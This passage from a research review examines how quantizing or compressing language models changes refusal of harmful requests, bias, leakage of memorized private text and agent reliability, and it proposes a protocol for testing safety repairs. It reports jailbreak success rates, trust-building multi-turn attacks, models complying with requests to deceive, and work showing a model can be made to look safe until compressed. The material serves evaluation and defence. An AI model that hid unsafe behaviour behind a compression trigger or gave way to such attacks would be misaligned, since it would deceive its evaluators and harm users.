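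*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three precisions (16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. Safety deteriorated most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

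The combined damage was mostly less than the sum of the two separate effects. Prasad and Pal describe the interaction as largely sub-additive, with an index ranging from −0.195 to +0.045. The result may not hold for other 4-bit formats, because the study used only AWQ and Kaya found that formats with the same number of bits can affect refusal differently.

Higher temperature mainly made individual decisions less stable. In vulnerable models, up to 53.0% of decisions flipped at T = 1, even where the average attack success rate changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the flip rate rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. Across the study's four models, compliance was lowest at T = 1, but according to the study, this may reflect less coherent answers rather than greater safety.

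Other studies found that average scores were fairly stable. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test of the same name, ran it three times on each of 26 open models and found little variation in overall refusal. Averages can stay stable even when individual answers change, because random changes across hundreds of answers largely cancel out. Temperature can still shift the average in some models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising it from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones.

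Instability matters when a user can repeat a request. In the example with a 2-point lead, the model answers 11.9% of the time at T = 1, so the chance of at least one answer in ten independent attempts is 72%.

### A minimal test protocol

A credible test of a repair doesn't need a lot of computing power. Kaya's logged experiments covered dozens of model versions and took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The following steps would address most of the faults described above.

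1. Choose the main test, judge and settings in advance. Tune the repair on one set of prompts and report results on another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For paired yes-or-no labels, it reduces to about 7.8d/δ², where d is the share of labels expected to change and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of labels change, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 310 prompts and a 2-point effect about 1,950.

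2. Compare the original, compressed and repaired versions on the same prompts. Apply the repair to the full-precision model too, a control that the Q-resafe experiments lacked. Add a placebo, such as restoring or training the same number of randomly chosen weights.

3. Include a version that should show almost no change, such as an 8-bit copy, and one with its refusals deliberately removed. If the test can't detect the second, it is not sensitive enough.

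4. Use the same software and settings as the deployed model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* found that simply storing the cache in a standard 8-bit format reversed 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals.

5. Test at temperature 0 and at the temperature that users will get, with several samples per prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers makes small effects easier to detect. Let the answers run long enough that few are cut off.

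6. Label incoherent answers separately from refusals and harmful answers. Have people who don't know which version wrote each answer check every pair that the judge labels differently, plus a random sample of the rest.

7. Publish b and c, the confidence intervals and the number of flips, along with the rate of over-refusal. To claim that a repair preserved safety, set a tolerance in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it. Kaya used 5 points in either direction. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a very small test will almost always produce one.

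8. Test several current models of different sizes and families. Much of the evidence for repairing quantized models still comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023. A developer who plans to release a particular quantized file should test that file.

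## What do refusal tests miss?

A compressed model can pass refusal tests and still give stereotyped answers, reproduce private text from its training data or invent steps in a procedure. Researchers have tested compressed models for all of these harms, though less thoroughly than for lost refusals. They have rarely checked whether a safety repair affects these harms.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

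*QuantiBias* tests whether compressed models bring stereotypes into their answers to open-ended questions. Its 320 prompts cover eight languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish). In one prompt, a user asks whether business workshops in Lisbon and Havana should keep to a strict schedule. In another, a landlord wants help writing to tenants who owe rent, some of them students and some middle-aged.

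The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B, in per cent, by measured bits per weight. Two judge models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, scored the open-ended answers. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family as the tested model.

| Test | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
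| Unbiased multiple-choice answers (BBQ) | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotyped open-ended answers, Claude as judge | not tested | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotyped open-ended answers, Qwen as judge | not tested | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

The refusal and multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but Claude found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. Ferrara concludes that a compressed model can pass the usual checks and still reach users "markedly more biased". The table doesn't show that compression increased bias, because he did not run the open-ended test on the original 16-bit model, which may give stereotyped answers just as often.

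With further compression, the rate nearly doubled when Qwen was the judge but stayed roughly flat when Claude was, and Ferrara calls the rise provisional. Claude's result deserves more weight because, on a separate set of 160 answers, Claude agreed with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% of the time, while Qwen's scores were uncorrelated with either model's. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 1.13-bit version comes from the same underlying model as the others.

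The level of bias is uncertain too. An independent judge re-scored 48 of the 1.13-bit model's answers that Qwen had marked as stereotyped, and found no biased content in ten of them. Some of the judge's findings of bias also look doubtful. In one case, a user mentioned colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador and asked for a paragraph praising the team's dedication, and the answer thanked those colleagues for their dedication, creativity and team spirit. Other users asked outright for a stereotype, such as a joke based on a cliché about Chinese people, so models don't always "volunteer" stereotypes, to use Ferrara's word.

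The paper's best evidence that compression increases bias comes from a second benchmark, CEB, which measures how often a model continues a text in a biased way. According to the independent judge, the rate rose from 13.5% at 5.24 bits to 23.0% at 2.79 bits. With about 960 answers per version, the margin of error on this 9.5-point rise is roughly 3.4 points. But this comparison doesn't cover the step from 16 bits to 4, which matters to far more users. In five other model families, the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit versions were all within the margin of error, but Claude scored only 60 answers per version, so the test could have missed a 15-point difference.

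Ferrara explains the contrast between refusal and open-ended bias by the thin-margin account. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests but seldom train them not to bring up stereotypes, so models refuse by a wide margin and avoid stereotypes by a narrow one. In his formula, each extra bit halves the rounding error, so a behaviour with half the margin needs one more bit to be equally stable. The account predicts that bias rises as precision falls, which Claude found on CEB but not clearly on the main test.

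Asking the model to reason before answering roughly halved the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, with Qwen as judge. It made little difference for Gemma-4-31B, so developers can't assume that a remedy for one model will work for another.

### Bias before and after compression

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared four original models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with seven quantized versions of each. The table shows two of the models, quantized with AWQ. The bias score measures how far a model's answers follow stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the question. Toxicity is the percentage of continuations that are toxic when the prompt invites toxic text.

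| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias score (BBQ) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, bias score (BBQ) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | 88.9 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, toxicity | 56.5 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 19.4 |

Llama's answers became more stereotyped at every bit-width, while Qwen's did not. The quantization method also mattered. SmoothQuant, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, lowered Llama's score to 2.3. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantization tends to slightly increase stereotypes and unfair decisions in written answers, especially at low precision, and has little effect on sentiment.

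Toxicity fell in both models, but some of the fall may come from lost ability. Llama's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 63.1% to 42.6% at 3 bits, and a model that is worse at following instructions will also be worse at following prompts that invite toxic output.

The choice of bias test can reverse the result. Some tests compare the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it assigns to the opposite sentence. Quantization seemed to reduce bias by this measure, but Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the models had become less certain rather than less biased, because they gave lower probabilities to both sentences.

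In a larger comparison of ten models with five quantized versions each, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that bias was about as likely to fall as to rise. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the average bias scores had changed significantly. Many more individual answers changed. In a test with five-turn conversations, 21% of the final answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average score did not change significantly.

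Averages can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. To tell whether compression harmed a particular group, a developer therefore needs a separate score for that group.

### Memorized text

Compression doesn't reliably remove private data that a model has memorized. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested the Pythia models, for which lists of memorized training passages are public. Each test gave a model the first 32 tokens of a memorized passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The 1-billion-parameter model did so for 83.0% of passages at 16 bits and 59.6% at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose only from 7.58 to 7.90.

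The 160-million-parameter model kept 39% and the 410-million-parameter model kept 27%. Sasi argues that larger models keep more of their memorized text after quantization, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three sizes and the share kept doesn't rise steadily with size.

How much training data a quantized model leaks can depend more on the quantization method than on the number of bits. In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on real company emails mixed with invented ones that contained random reference numbers. They then gave quantized versions of the model the opening of each invented email. The AWQ and GPTQ versions reproduced none of the reference numbers, while the Q4_K_M version reproduced 5.3% of them.

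Kapelinski and Kreutz link the difference to calibration. Protecting the parts of the model that the calibration texts use shifts rounding error onto other parts, including some that help predict rare tokens. If they are right, the process that can remove a model's refusals can also remove secrets it has memorized.

Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, found that quantization lowered a different privacy risk, *membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a text was in the training data. Sasi objects that membership inference is a poor guide to whether the model will print the text itself.

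### False statements, agents and long conversations

Quantization seems to affect some kinds of truthfulness more than others. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that quantization did not affect results on most tests of logic and common sense but worsened them on *imitative falsehoods*, popular misconceptions that models learn from human writing. Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit Qwen3-4B also complied more often with requests to deceive. There seems to be no published comparison of compressed and original models on dangerous advice, such as wrong drug doses, although the medical literature may contain one.

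An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, often with software tools. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested one skill that agents need. They gave models two written procedures, asked for the exact steps of one, and counted the steps in the answer that didn't belong to it. They mainly studied *low-rank compression*, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones.

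Low-rank compression raised Mistral-7B's perplexity by 7%, within the 15% that Kennedy and Kennedy treat as the usual limit, but the compressed model made 1.7 more wrong steps per answer than the original (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). A pruned version with 18% higher perplexity added no wrong steps. Quantized versions passed at moderate compression and failed only when compressed further.

They attribute the failures to errors that are large and concentrated in a few directions, whereas pruning spreads its errors out. A check for these two properties needs only the model's weights, and it classified six compressed models correctly. However, they chose its thresholds using the same six models, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

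The models in this experiment only listed steps and used no tools. The experiment shows that compression can make an agent less reliable, which could be dangerous in a factory or a hospital, but it doesn't show that compression makes an agent more willing to do harm. There seems to be no published test of whether ordinary quantization makes agents more likely to carry out harmful tasks with real tools.

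Refusal tests can also miss failures that emerge over long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models gave fewer safe answers as users persisted, even when they had answered safely at first, but it did not study compression. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* includes 12 multi-turn conversations. In some, the user first builds trust, for example by claiming to teach chemistry. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost six of its eight refusals, while Mistral-7B kept all six. The numbers are tiny, and the experiment compressed the cache, not the weights. There doesn't seem to be a similar test of models with quantized weights.

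### Do repairs reduce these harms?

Bias is the only one of these harms for which researchers have clearly tested a repair in compressed models. Al Hakim and colleagues measured fairness as well as refusal when they left critical weights unrounded, and the gains were modest, possibly because there was little damage to repair. Qwen2.5-7B's combined score on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, improved under all five quantization methods they tried, although they state in their abstract that quantization consistently degrades fairness. Their StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores also come from sentence probabilities, so a model can appear fairer simply because it has become less certain. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) proposes another bias-aware way to quantize models.

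Nobody seems to have tested whether any repair for compressed models affects how often they stereotype people in open-ended answers, repeat memorized text or invent steps, but such side effects are plausible. Q-resafe trains a quantized model to prefer the original model's answers, which could bring back some of the original's memorized text along with its refusals. A repair that makes a model more cautious might reduce stereotypes, but it might also make the model refuse ordinary questions about particular groups.

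### Which version needs testing?

Many files can share one model name, because anyone can compress an open model and choose the method, the number of bits and the calibration texts. Kaya's 4-bit versions of the same model differed in safety, and the versions Kapelinski and Kreutz tested differed in how much private text they revealed. A test of one file is therefore weak evidence about another file with the same name.

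Bit labels don't fully describe how a compressed model is stored or run. In *QuantiBias*, a Qwen3.6-27B file labelled 4-bit averaged 5.24 bits per weight, and one labelled 2-bit averaged 2.79. The file labelled 2-bit stored its feed-forward weights at 2.14 bits, its attention weights at 3.55 and its output layer at 4.53. Kapelinski and Kreutz put AWQ at about 4.25 bits and Q4_K_M at about 4.7, though people call both "4-bit". Even identical files can behave differently, because some software does the arithmetic at 16 bits and some at 4.

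In his paper, Ferrara reports that labels overstate compression, because the mixed-precision files contain 11% to 40% more bits than their names suggest. In an essay for a general audience, he wrongly writes that labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. In the paper, three to 14 is how many times smaller the compressed files are than the 16-bit original.

Some models have no mismatch between tested and released versions. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with their largest weight matrices already at 4 bits, and that every published benchmark score for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking comes from the 4-bit version that users get.

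Security is another reason to test the released version. *QuantiBias* cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) showing that someone can make a model look safe until it is compressed.

Ferrara's main policy argument holds despite the error about labels. An evaluation is valid only for the version tested, so he wants each one to state the precision and configuration and to include open-ended questions in more than one language. He mentions the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples of rules that increasingly depend on model evaluations, but he cites no provision in either law on compressed versions. He therefore leaves open whether a developer who evaluates a 16-bit model and releases a 4-bit one must test again, and who would be responsible for a compressed version that a volunteer made from open weights. The answers probably depend on whether each law treats compression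 as a change to the model.

Testing every file in full would be expensive, but results from Hua and colleagues suggest testing low-bit files first. Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of average bias scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. Answers were also 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original model was uncertain as when it was confident. A developer could run the prompts that produced uncertain answers on each new file as a quick check. This sample would exaggerate how often answers change overall, so the developer would still need a representative set of prompts to estimate the real rate.
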